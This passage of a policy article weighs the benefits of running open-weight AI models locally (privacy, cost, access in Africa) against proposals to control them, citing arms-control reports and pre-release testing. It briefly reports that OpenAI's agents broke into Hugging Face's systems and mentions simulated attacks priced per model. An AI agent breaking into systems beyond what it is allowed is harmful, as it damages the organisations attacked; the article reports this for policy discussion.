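Running a model at home also has benefits that a provider can't fully match, most obviously privacy. For some advanced models, Google keeps customers' prompts and the answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's policy. A law firm that runs a model on its own desktop can work on clients' files without creating such a record. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and it is unclear how much of this monitoring privacy law allows even on commercial platforms. Extending it to private computers would be harder to justify.

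Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. AISI estimates that one simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far. When customers host a model themselves, no provider can change or retire it. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

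People who defend computer systems use these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls that overstated, and one successful defence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from these models.

For many people, a cloud service isn't a good alternative. Africa has 18 per cent of the world's population but less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to *Looking beyond the cloud*, a report by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Power cuts and slow connections interrupt cloud services. These services are also priced in dollars, so they cost local customers more when their currency falls. GSMA expects smartphones to account for 81 per cent of mobile connections in Africa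 by 2030, up from 51 per cent in 2023, and these phones can already run speech recognition and small language models offline. GSMA acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on how well this works or what it costs.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that strict controls take great effort even when they work. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Published model weights have no such bottleneck. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* expresses much more concern about terrorists using local models, but it also concludes that nuclear-style verification is no longer enough.

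These burdens come mainly from rules on how people use models at home. Requiring a test before release would be less of a burden, and how much less depends on which models the test covers. A farmer who uses a phone offline for advice needs a model with a few billion parameters, which a rule for the most capable models wouldn't cover. Such a rule would affect security researchers, because they want the same models that worry regulators. While a model like GLM-5.3 is held back, they have to request access from a company that keeps its models closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using their strongest models for hacking.
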